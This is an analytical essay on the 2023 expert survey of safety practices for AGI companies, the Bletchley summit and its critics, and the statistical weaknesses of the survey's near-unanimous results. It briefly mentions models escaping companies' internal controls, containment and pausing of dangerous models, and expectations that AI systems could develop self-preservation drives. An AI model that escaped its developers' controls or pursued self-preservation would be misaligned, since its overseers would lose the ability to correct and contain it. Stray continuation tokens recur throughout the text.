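On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made a broader complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla signed it, as did union federations from Europe and the United States. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed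 opportunity’* also listed Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council, as signatories.

The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They called the summit "a closed door event" at which civil society had only a "selective and limited" role. They thought it dwelt too much on the remote risks of frontier systems, "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They argued that millions of people were already living with the harms of AI, with algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime. They thought that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, which they did not ask the government to ignore. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*,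 Cantwell-Corn (2023), a campaigner at Connected by Data, described the problem as the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests".

The letter does not mention the survey or the catalogue, but its argument can be extended to both. The software that dismisses a delivery driver is unlikely to be a frontier model, so even a strict list of practices for frontier AI companies won't help the driver. In the survey, the practice closest to the campaigners' concerns was probably notifying people whom a model will harm, and it was among the five least popular. A group of trade unionists and human rights lawyers would very likely have ranked it higher and started with a different list.

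Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had said that only 100 people could come because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. People at these events raised job losses, discrimination and disinformation, and officials promised that the new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms as well as extreme risks. Officials also warned readers not to take the views they had collected as "a majority or consensus view".

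Sunak defended the agenda in a speech on 26 October. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk now, but that the consequences would be serious enough that governments should attend to it anyway.

The guest list supports part of the complaint. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 46 organisations under academia and civil society and about 40 companies and related bodies, so "dominated by Big Tech" is an exaggeration by a count of names, though that is a crude measure of influence. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were invited. But the list contains no trade unions. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, noticed that no regulators attended either, although British ones took part in a fringe event.

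Critics who attended the summit made much the same case. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), dated 1 November, civil society participants called for regulation of well-established harms and wanted governments to begin by enforcing laws that already applied to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which attended the summit, also published the statement. On 2 November, Amba Kak, who led the AI Now Institute, told ministers and company executives that the world was at risk of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Inviting a few more critics would not have met this objection, because it was about which problems to address.

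Polling suggests that a group extending beyond AGI safety specialists would not have rejected the practices on the lists. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of US adults support requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and that 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Respondents were also suspicious of the industry, with 43% expecting rules drafted by companies to mainly benefit the companies and only 9% expecting them to mainly protect the public. A broader group might therefore have kept the audits, added protections for workers and made the whole list compulsory. Like the survey, however, the poll did not mention trade-offs, which makes independent review easy to support.

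The Unjournal's reviewer suspected that safety-minded people were over-represented, in which case the survey exaggerates how much experts in general support strict rules. The letter's signatories suspected that companies had too much influence. If so, the lists may be too lenient. Both suspicions could be true of a sample in which many of the safety researchers work for the companies.

Schuett and colleagues agreed that creating best practices "should be an inclusive process" and recommended surveying the public and using participatory methods.

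### Agreement on too little

Soares published his commentary for MIRI on 31 October, the day after the open letter. While the campaigners thought the summit gave too much attention to extreme risks, he thought the government had not taken them seriously enough, because in his view any technical progress toward AI smarter than people carried an unacceptable level of risk.

He nevertheless went through the government's nine requests one by one and found most of them "fine asks". He considered evaluations at least harmless, monitoring for misuse reasonable, and reporting to governments clearly good. He mainly hoped that evaluations and red teaming might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He also wanted an independent assessment of the risks and a plan for what to do when the tests showed danger, both of which he found missing.

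If a panel of actuaries assessed the risk, as Soares proposed, the public would not have to take each company's word for its safety. He added that a company could in principle pay something like an insurance premium to the people it put at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the actuaries estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a company's model causes $1 trillion of damage. The premium would be about $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the company $500 million a year. The survey's statement on audits contains no such incentive. But the premium depends on estimating that probability, and later attempts to quantify AI risk have produced very uncertain numbers. Soares was also concerned with human extinction, for which no premium could compensate anybody.

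He thought the missing plan had to come from governments, since a pause by the leading companies would not stop the smaller groups behind them. When the government spoke of identifying and addressing emerging risks, it seemed to him to assume that companies could fix whatever they found. But they might find dangers that nobody could fix until long after the technology had become cheap and widespread. He wanted governments to limit computing power, track AI chips centrally and stop the development of better ones. No company could do these things alone, so he considered the request for company policies useful but a low priority.

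His colleague on the commentary, Matthew Gray, read the companies' answers more closely and found little to judge unless a company disputed a request or gave an obviously bad answer. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and Gray did not know whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful evaluation would have to consider the companies' track records.

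Other readers defended the idea of scaling policies. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, described them as "conditional pauses". A company can avoid the pause by getting its safeguards ready in time, which gives it a reason to start early. The commenter argued that it makes sense to write the rules one stage at a time, since nobody can see very far ahead.

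A critic replied that a company might choose a standard it could easily meet and so never pause. Anthropic, for example, had promised to define tests for the fourth level on its scale of danger before it first trained a model at the third, and the critic thought a blog post would be enough to keep that promise. The deeper worry was that if governments copied these policies into law, companies might be free to keep scaling until an auditor proved that a model was dangerous, whereas other high-risk industries have to show that their products are safe.

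The defender partly agreed, and thought it was probably safer to put the burden of proof on those who wanted to scale. But a company might need to train a larger model to get the evidence that training it was safe. Someone who accepts this will be tempted to let companies go ahead in small steps, as the UK catalogue did, while Soares would see it as a reason not to go ahead.

The government gave its own partial answer on 2 November. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown report that Sunak did not want companies to "mark their own homework", but also rejected requiring them to prove their systems safe. He saw monitoring and testing as mainly the government's job. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies, backed cooperation between governments and developers. China attended the summit but is not on that list.

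Government testing partly provides the independent assessment that Soares wanted, although finding out what a model can do is not the same as estimating the chance of a disaster. Testing does not supply the missing plan, which the survey had also left as an open question.

### Three questions of fact

The four readings are partly compatible. Soares, for instance, could accept that the experts meant what they said and still think they were discussing the wrong things. Some of the dispute is about values, such as how to weigh a worker's dismissal today against a small chance of catastrophe later, and no survey will resolve that. But much of it depends on three factual questions.

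One reading is that the agreement reflects whom the researchers and officials asked. If people with different jobs and views of AI supported the same practices, asking a narrow group did little to produce the agreement, even if it shaped the list. If support came mainly from people who already shared a view of the risks, the 98% figure describes that group and not experts in general.

Another is how the researchers worded the questions. If respondents still support a statement when it specifies a delay, an auditor or a threshold, that is much better evidence of agreement than support for the general idea. If support drops sharply, The Unjournal's reviewers were right to call the result agreement in principle.

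The fourth reading judges the agreement by what companies did afterwards. Schuett and colleagues hoped that broad support would lead to detailed practices and that companies would adopt them. Soares wrote that what mattered was companies' behaviour, not their written answers. If companies brought in outside auditors and held models back when the results were bad, the agreement was useful despite its vagueness. If they ran the tests and released the models whatever the results, Soares was right about what the lists lacked.

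## Whether the agreement came from who was asked

Of the 51 people who answered the GovAI survey, 25 (49%) worked at AGI companies. The paper gives 43.9% because it counts them as a share of the 57 answers, as respondents could name more than one sector. Academia accounted for 13 answers and civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) for another 13. Nobody reported working for a government, although Schuett and colleagues had meant to cover that sector.

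Thirty-three respondents allowed the researchers to publish their names. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, which therefore supplied at least a fifth of the whole sample. One worked at Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation. The other 13 company employees are probably among the 18 people who stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which companies they came from.

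Some respondents were rating ideas that they had helped to develop. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind was the lead author of "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which argued for dangerous capability evaluations. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford had written "Auditing large language models" with Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, and the survey's statement on governance audits came partly from that paper. Robert Trager worked at GovAI itself. Such people know the practices and their weaknesses well, but few were likely to think the whole idea was mistaken.

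### The 41 people who did not reply

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, and 41 did not answer. If 50 respondents supported a practice, support among all 92 could have been anywhere from 54% (50 out of 92), if all 41 had opposed it, to 99% (91 out of 92), if all 41 had supported it.

| Practice | Support among the 51 | If all 41 disagreed | If all 41 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits, and the other practices at 98% | 98% | 54% | 99% |
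| Pausing if a model is sufficiently dangerous | 92% | 51% | 96% |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 78% | 43% | 88% |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 73% | 40% | 85% |

Sixteen of the 30 compulsory statements would have kept a majority among the 92 even if nobody else had agreed, because at least 47 people agreed with each of them. No optional statement passes this test, since at most 39 people rated any of them.

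The worst case is far-fetched because it requires all 41 AI safety specialists who did not respond to object to risk assessment. Most people who ignore a questionnaire do so because they are busy. If half of the 41 had agreed, support for the top practices would still have been about 77%.

Non-response can skew a survey in less dramatic ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored an invitation to a large survey of AI researchers. She generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and thought such surveys might attract junior people who get less email, or people keen to be heard.

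The GovAI researchers often knew the people they invited. This probably helped them reach a response rate of 55%, which is high for a survey of AI experts, but it may also have made allies more likely to reply than critics.

### Why the 98% has no margin of error

The calculation above covers only the 92 people on the researchers' list. Even with a margin of error, it cannot be used to estimate the views of experts the researchers did not invite.

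For a simple random sample, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of respondents who agree and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.98 and n = 51, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. It would still be wrong to say that 98% of experts support audits, give or take four points, partly because that range runs past 100%.

If researchers pick names at random from a full list of experts, they will sometimes get a few too many enthusiasts or a few too many sceptics by chance. The formula for the margin of error estimates how large these imbalances tend to be. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise rather than at random, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew.

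Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 people in the world counted as experts on AI safety and governance in 2023. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 of them, so the other 408 had no chance of taking part. If all 92 had replied and support had stayed at 98%, the formula's margin would have fallen from 3.8 points to 2.9, but any difference between the 92 and the other 408 would not have changed.

Schuett and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals around their mean scores. These intervals give a fair idea of how much the 51 respondents differed from one another, but they don't show how far the respondents' average is from the average of all experts.

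Pollsters who cannot get a perfectly random sample often correct for it by weighting. Verasight, whose 2026 poll found that 89% of US adults support independent review of the most powerful systems, weighted its 1,690 respondents by age, race, sex, income, education, region and whether they lived in a metropolitan area, and reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. Weighting works if the pollster knows the population's makeup. There is no census of AI experts, so nobody can say how many company employees or sceptics a balanced sample should contain.

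### Company staff and everyone else

Schuett and colleagues reported that AGI company staff agreed with the practices more than other respondents did. Mean scores were 1.54 for company staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and the researchers reported that company staff differed significantly from each of the other groups. They thought this suggested that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. It could equally mean that company staff like a list that starts from what their own companies do, and the finding is too weak to support either conclusion.

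Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first scores higher, with ties counting as half. With 25 company staff and 13 academics, there are 25 × 13 = 325 comparisons, so U cannot exceed 325. They reported a U of 325,295, so they must have compared individual ratings instead of people, treating each person's answers to up to 50 statements as if they came from different people.

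This makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who gives top marks freely will do so again and again. A standard correction estimates how many independent ratings the data are worth:

effective number = total ratings ÷ (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation)

Respondents gave about 45 ratings each, so the 25 company staff gave roughly 1,125. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), those ratings would carry as much information as about 79 independent ones, which is 1,125 ÷ (1 + 44 × 0.3). Colleagues at one company may also think alike, which would lower that number further.

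The comparison with civil society also seems to contain a mistake, either in the calculation or in the reporting. Even if all 25 company staff and all 13 civil society respondents had rated all 50 statements, U could be at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500, but the reported value is 1,106,715.

The overall means are also hard to reconcile with the paper's tables. Averaging the published scores for the 50 statements gives about 1.42 for company staff and 1.39 for academia and civil society together. The average for academia alone is about 1.45, which would put academics slightly ahead of company staff, whereas the overall means put them well behind.

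The scores for single statements are more informative. The table compares company staff with the 22 people from academia and civil society whose answers the paper reports together:

| Practice | AGI company staff | Academia and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 |
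| External red teams | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Publishing the results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Access to deployed models for independent researchers | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| An internal audit team that reports to the board | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |

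AGI company employees and the other respondents hardly differ on the most popular practices. Only one of the 51 respondents did not agree with audits, so at least 25 of the 26 people who did not report working at an AGI company (96%) supported them. The same holds for the other practices with 98% agreement. Removing all the company employees would therefore barely change the near-unanimity.

Lower down the table, company staff were more supportive of letting other researchers look at their models and less supportive of giving governments advance notice. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single statement. The pattern would fit a preference for self-regulation, but a group of 12 people rated some of these practices, so two or three strong opinions could produce a gap of this size.

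If the sample did bias the result, the more likely cause is that people inside and outside the companies belonged to the same professional circle.

### How independent the lists were

Several organisations whose staff answered the survey in the spring were also involved in the UK catalogue. The UK government thanked contributors including GovAI, the research organisation RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Robert Trager of GovAI, Jason Matheny of RAND, and James Ginns and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had all answered the survey. Staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies that saw the draft, had also answered it.

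The overlap was partial. Officials mostly thanked organisations rather than individuals, so the same people may not have been involved. They also consulted the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Computer Society, none of which appears among the affiliations of the survey's named respondents.

A third list from October 2023 came from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. The Partnership was already working on shared safety protocols in May, when Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings could inform the work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) traced 27 safety measures to earlier documents, including the Partnership's guidance. The next table uses their attributions for the Partnership on AI column and the documents themselves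 for the other columns. A dash in that column means only that Uuk and colleagues did not attribute the practice to the guidance.

| Practice | GovAI survey (May) | Company commitments (July) | Partnership on AI (October) | UK catalogue (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Yes, as red teaming | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing information about safety or security problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
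| Risk assessment before release | Yes | Partly, through testing | Yes | Yes |
| Risk governance, such as internal audit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Strong security for models | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Identity checks on customers | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Pausing when a model is too dangerous | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Telling a government about large training runs in advance | Yes | No | – | Yes |
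| Marking AI-generated content | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Filtering users' requests and models' answers | No | No | – | Yes |
| Checking training data for dangerous material | No | No | – | Yes |

Outside testing appears on all four lists, but not independently. The survey's statement on audits came from OpenAI's announced plans, and the UK government started its list from the July commitments, which OpenAI had signed.

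The UK column contains every practice in the table, but this does not show wide agreement on each one. Officials set out to collect promising ideas from companies, universities and civil society, so a practice did not need much support to be included.

Uuk and colleagues list the July commitments as a source for both third-party audits and risk-focused governance structures such as board risk committees, but the commitments mention neither audits nor board committees. Uuk and colleagues explain that they used some sources for "conceptual inspiration". That is reasonable for designing a questionnaire, but a reader who measured agreement by counting the listed sources would overestimate it.

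### Asking a wider group about the same practices

A survey of experts from a different circle would be a better test, but the GovAI survey's closest predecessor drew on much the same community. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. It chose people who knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work motivated by AI's effects on the very long-term future. Two staff members of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, were among the GovAI survey's named respondents.

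The survey's main question was a good one because it asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and money for one goal is not available for another. But Rethink Priorities shares the summary only on request and with rules about repeating it, so the survey provides no public numbers for the comparison.

Uuk and colleagues invited a wider range of experts, 303 in all, from five areas: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seventy-six completed the survey, a response rate of 25%, and another 29 started but did not finish. About 29 of the 76 were AI safety specialists and six worked in industry.

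The survey had few industry respondents partly because most of the industry staff invited did not reply. By the published percentages, about 52 of the people invited worked in industry and six of them replied, a rate of 12%. Academics and nonprofit staff replied at more than twice that rate. Uuk and colleagues thought that with so few industry respondents they might have missed practical knowledge, and that their sample might lean towards people who worry about AI.

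They asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. Several measures resemble statements in the GovAI survey:

| Practice | GovAI survey: companies should do it | Uuk and colleagues: it would reduce the risk (lowest and highest of four risks) |
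|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents and security threats | 96% for incidents, 92% for security | 70% to 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | 70% to 86% |
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 62% to 87% |
| Risk governance | 79% for a chief risk officer, 81% for a board committee, 86% for internal audit | 59% to 79% |
| Stopping at a danger point | 92% for pausing if a model is sufficiently dangerous | 51% to 78% for red lines set by a third party |
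| Protecting whistleblowers | One respondent suggested it | 66% to 75% |

Support is lower in the right-hand column but still above half in every case. The wider sample may explain some of the drop. The different question may too, because an expert can think audits worthwhile in general and still doubt that they would do much about discrimination. Some respondents wrote that auditors might struggle to find biases or slow-moving risks.

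Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the ten measures that would work best together. This is a harder test than a rating scale because experts could not pick everything they liked. Nearly two-thirds picked third-party audits, far more than the 37% expected if experts had chosen ten of the 27 measures at random. The researchers recommended eight measures partly because each appeared in more than 40% of the selections, but a share just above 40% is hardly distinguishable from random choice.

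The survey's main weakness is that respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. None of this was true of audits in 2023. Uuk and colleagues warned that the results may therefore overstate how well the measures would work in practice, and that a high percentage does not necessarily mean experts want the measure adopted.

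This study isn't fully independent of the GovAI survey either. Noemi Dreksler worked on both, and Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the earlier list. One of their criteria for including a measure was that experts had recommended it before. Risto Uuk and two co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had also contributed to the UK catalogue. The study does add a mostly different group of respondents, including specialists in elections, infrastructure and discrimination. Most respondents also thought that risk assessments and outside audits would help. The GovAI researchers' choice of people probably made the 98% figure higher than it would have been with a broader group, but it is unlikely to have turned a minority view into a majority one.

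### Researchers who do not specialise in AI safety

Most people who build AI systems or publish research on them are not safety specialists, and they disagree much more about the danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

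Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that the risks are generally overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among respondents in industry.

Field found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Schuett and colleagues found no clear clusters in their data, perhaps because the sample was small or because they had mostly invited people who held the second view.

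The divide matters because several practices in the GovAI survey presuppose a serious danger. A researcher who thinks AI will remain a controllable tool has little reason to want military-grade security or a plan for containing models, but might still support red teaming, which also finds ordinary faults. Scepticism about catastrophe evidently doesn't imply hostility to safety work, since only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and those in industry were the least inclined to think so.

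Field's survey has obvious limits. Nine in ten of the people asked did not respond, and the few safety researchers who did came mostly from the fellowship programme where Field was working. The survey also asked about beliefs, not about what companies should do.

A larger survey points the same way. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team believes is a record. They asked whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices", or the priorities of technology companies, reflected what researchers think. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), dates the survey to summer 2024. One team member summarised the result on existential threat in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

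Other researchers have formed a different impression. The research project AI Impacts describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A respondent can think AI is unsafe without thinking it threatens human existence, so survey results depend heavily on which of the two the survey asks about.

The closest evidence on what developers should do comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports AI researchers' views on systems that might have experiences of their own. Of 264 who answered, 68% agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now against the harms and risks, while 41% favoured government regulation now and 40% opposed it. The topic is too far from audits and red teaming for a direct comparison, but the researchers supported action by companies more than action by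 governments. Respondents to the GovAI survey were also less supportive of registering training runs with a state actor or notifying one before deployment, although nearly all of them wanted companies to report accidents to state actors.

### Experts on AI risk and policy

A panel that compared AI risks in detail gave much more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the following five years.

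The panel's average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The panel assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators.

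This supports one assumption behind the 2023 lists, that the companies building the models should do much of the work. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask about particular practices, so we can't tell whether their panel would have chosen audits. The mitigations in their second scenario are also not the same as the GovAI list.

Their panel was not entirely new either. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both answered the GovAI survey, are among the paper's co-authors, many of whom served as panellists. Anyone who agrees to three rounds of questions about AI risk probably finds the subject important. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as measured frequencies.

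Foreign policy experts, who are further from the field, were less optimistic about government. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 of them what AI governance would look like by 2035. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI development. They disagreed on almost everything else. These were forecasts, so a respondent could support every practice on the 2023 lists and still expect governments to fail to enforce them.

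Researchers can also choose a method that brings out disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "Policy Delphi" with 29 European experts in mid-2024. The organisers used the first round to find the issues the experts disagreed on most, asked them to justify their answers, and had them rank some issues against each other. Few of the experts came from industry, so the results are weak evidence of what companies would accept.

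## Whether the agreement came from how the questions were worded

The full survey statement on audits was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement, and their published data give a rough idea of how much.

### What the statements left open

No statement included the cost of a practice or how long it might delay a release. One came close to describing a trade-off, that "a significant fraction" of a company's employees should work on safety rather than capabilities. Nobody disagreed with it, but one respondent might have had 5% of the staff in mind and another 50%.

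Fifteen of the 50 statements applied to "powerful" models, a word the questionnaire did not define. Someone who thought GPT-4 was already powerful and someone picturing a system from the 2030s could both strongly agree. Other statements called for "appropriate" safety restrictions or "adequate" measures against espionage. These are hard to reject because few people would argue for inappropriate restrictions or inadequate measures.

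The questionnaire also left unclear who would make the decisions. Its statement on audits had the company "commission" them, which suggests the company would choose and pay the auditor. A respondent who wanted a regulator to choose the auditor could still have agreed, since a company-commissioned audit is better than none.

Few statements covered what a company should do after a bad result. Two concerned models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". One was that the company should pause development, and the other was that it should contain the model, for instance by cutting it off from outside networks. But no statement linked a failed audit or an alarming red-team report to the decision to release a model.

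### Whether respondents agreed out of habit

Survey researchers have long worried about acquiescence, the tendency to choose "agree", "yes" or "true" regardless of the question. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than five decades of research had documented the resulting bias. This bias can distort estimates of what people believe, as *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports.

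The GovAI survey was open to this bias. Agreeing with any of its 50 statements meant endorsing a safety practice, so someone who tended to agree with statements in general would have appeared to support every practice. Respondents also spent only about 13 seconds on each statement.

One way to measure acquiescence is to give half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. For example, one half could rate "companies should delay a release until the audit is complete" and the other half "companies should release on schedule even if the audit is incomplete". Suppose 75% agree with the first version and 35% with the second. If everyone answered from a firm view, the two figures should add up to about 100%. They add up to 110%, which suggests that about 10% of people agree with whatever they read. Leaving those people out, support for the delay is (75 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 72%.

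Schuett and colleagues did not use opposite statements, but their results still limit how much of the agreement acquiescence could explain. Anyone who agreed with everything would have agreed that companies should adopt enterprise risk management, and only 29 of the 51 respondents did. The other 22 were therefore not agreeing automatically. Since 50 of the 51 respondents supported third-party audits, at least 21 of those 22 did.

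But acquiescence can be weaker than this. It might move a respondent with no firm opinion from "neither" to "somewhat agree" without changing the answers of people who clearly objected. That would matter most for practices with lukewarm support, such as notifying a state actor before deployment, where 24 of the 37 people who agreed did so only somewhat. It would matter less for audits, where 43 people chose "strongly agree".

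Much of the research on acquiescence concerns the general public. Experts answering questions about their own field probably have firmer opinions, and these respondents were willing to disagree or say they didn't know. But they were also busy and answering a request from colleagues, so some of their agreement was probably politeness. A habit of agreeing may have added a few percentage points to the weaker results, but it is a poor explanation for the 98%. The vagueness of the statements is a more serious problem, because respondents could sincerely agree with the same statement while having different policies in mind.

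### General statements and more demanding ones

Some statements in the questionnaire were more demanding than the popular ones. The table pairs them with the popular ones. Asterisks mark optional statements, which fewer people rated.

| General statement | Agree | Strongly agree | More demanding statement | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% | 92% | Repeat the assessment after a significant update | 80% | 45% |
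| Assess risks before deployment | 98% | 92% | Do the same before using a model internally* | 78% | 28% |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 86% | Pause development if the capabilities are dangerous enough | 92% | 75% |
| Establish appropriate safety restrictions | 98% | 82% | Strongly consider releasing powerful models only through an API | 76% | 45% |
| Commission third-party audits | 98% | 84% | Let researchers from other AGI companies scrutinise the model* | 59% | 18% |

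Support averaged 77% for the five demanding statements, about 20 points lower than for the general ones, and the drop in strong agreement was much larger. Nearly everyone strongly agreed that a company should assess risks before deployment, but fewer than half strongly agreed that it should do so again after a significant update.

The same 51 people rated both statements in three of the pairs, so those gaps are not due to different respondents. Ten people did not agree that a company should repeat its risk assessment after an update, and only one did not agree with assessing risks in the first place. At least nine people therefore supported assessing risks but not repeating the assessment. By the same reasoning, at least 11 supported safety restrictions but not API-only release, and at least three supported testing for dangerous capabilities but not pausing in response to the results.

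Optional statements need more care, because the people who skipped them might have had different opinions. Thirty-six respondents rated the statement on internal use, and 28 of them agreed. If all 15 who skipped it had agreed too, support would have reached 84%. On the same assumption, support for scrutiny by other companies would have reached 69%. Both figures are still well below 98%.

But the statements in each pair differ in more than how specific they are:

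- **Updates.** Some updates are minor, and a respondent might think that a full reassessment would waste time. The statement also asked companies to treat an update like a new model in other respects.
- **Pausing.** This is a response to an evaluation, not a more precise description of one. Someone might want dangerous capabilities to trigger stronger security instead.
- **API-only release.** A person can support restrictions on powerful models and prefer different ones.
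- **Scrutiny by other companies.** A rival's researchers might learn trade secrets, and they are not independent in the way an auditor should be. Rejecting them is consistent with wanting a strict audit.

The practice on internal use may have ranked 45th of 50 in the survey because such use seemed less dangerous in 2023, when the survey's example was using a model to write code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) now treats internal use as a high priority, partly because models have escaped companies' internal controls.

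Nearly all respondents also supported some demanding statements. For example, 36 of the 37 people who rated the idea wanted companies to keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment, which is more work than testing them once. Respondents seem to have been more willing to ask for additional testing than to endorse a particular release method or outside examiner.

The comparison suggests that general wording helped turn a solid majority into near-unanimity. Even the least popular of these five statements had the support of most people who rated it, so the comparison doesn't suggest that the majority depended on the wording. However, none of the five mentioned a drawback, and support might fall further if one did.

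### Company staff and the practices that would bind them

Vague wording might matter most for employees of AGI companies, who would have to work under the practices. If they liked safety in general but not constraints on their employers, they should have given lower scores to statements that described a constraint. The table compares their mean scores with those of the 22 respondents from academia and civil society.

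| Practice | AGI company staff | Academia and civil society | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 | −0.68 |
| Pausing if a model is sufficiently dangerous | 1.36 | 1.91 | −0.55 |
| Complying with information security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 | −0.52 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 | −0.45 |
| Releasing powerful models only through an API | 1.08 | 1.47 | −0.39 |
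| Background checks on directors and key staff | 1.62 | 1.17 | +0.45 |
| Avoiding capability jumps | 0.89 | 0.42 | +0.47 |
| A board risk committee | 1.61 | 1.08 | +0.53 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other AGI companies | 1.22 | 0.25 | +0.97 |

The first five rows fit the suspicion. Pausing is the clearest case, because it would stop a company's main work, and two of the 51 respondents disagreed with it. The published averages imply that both worked at AGI companies. The 22 people from academia and civil society had a combined score of 42 out of a possible 44, which is too high for any of them to have disagreed. The 25 company employees had a combined score of 34. The total for all 51 respondents was 82, which leaves 6 for the four people in neither group, and they could not have reached 6 if one of them had a negative score. Most of the other employees of these companies still supported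 pausing.

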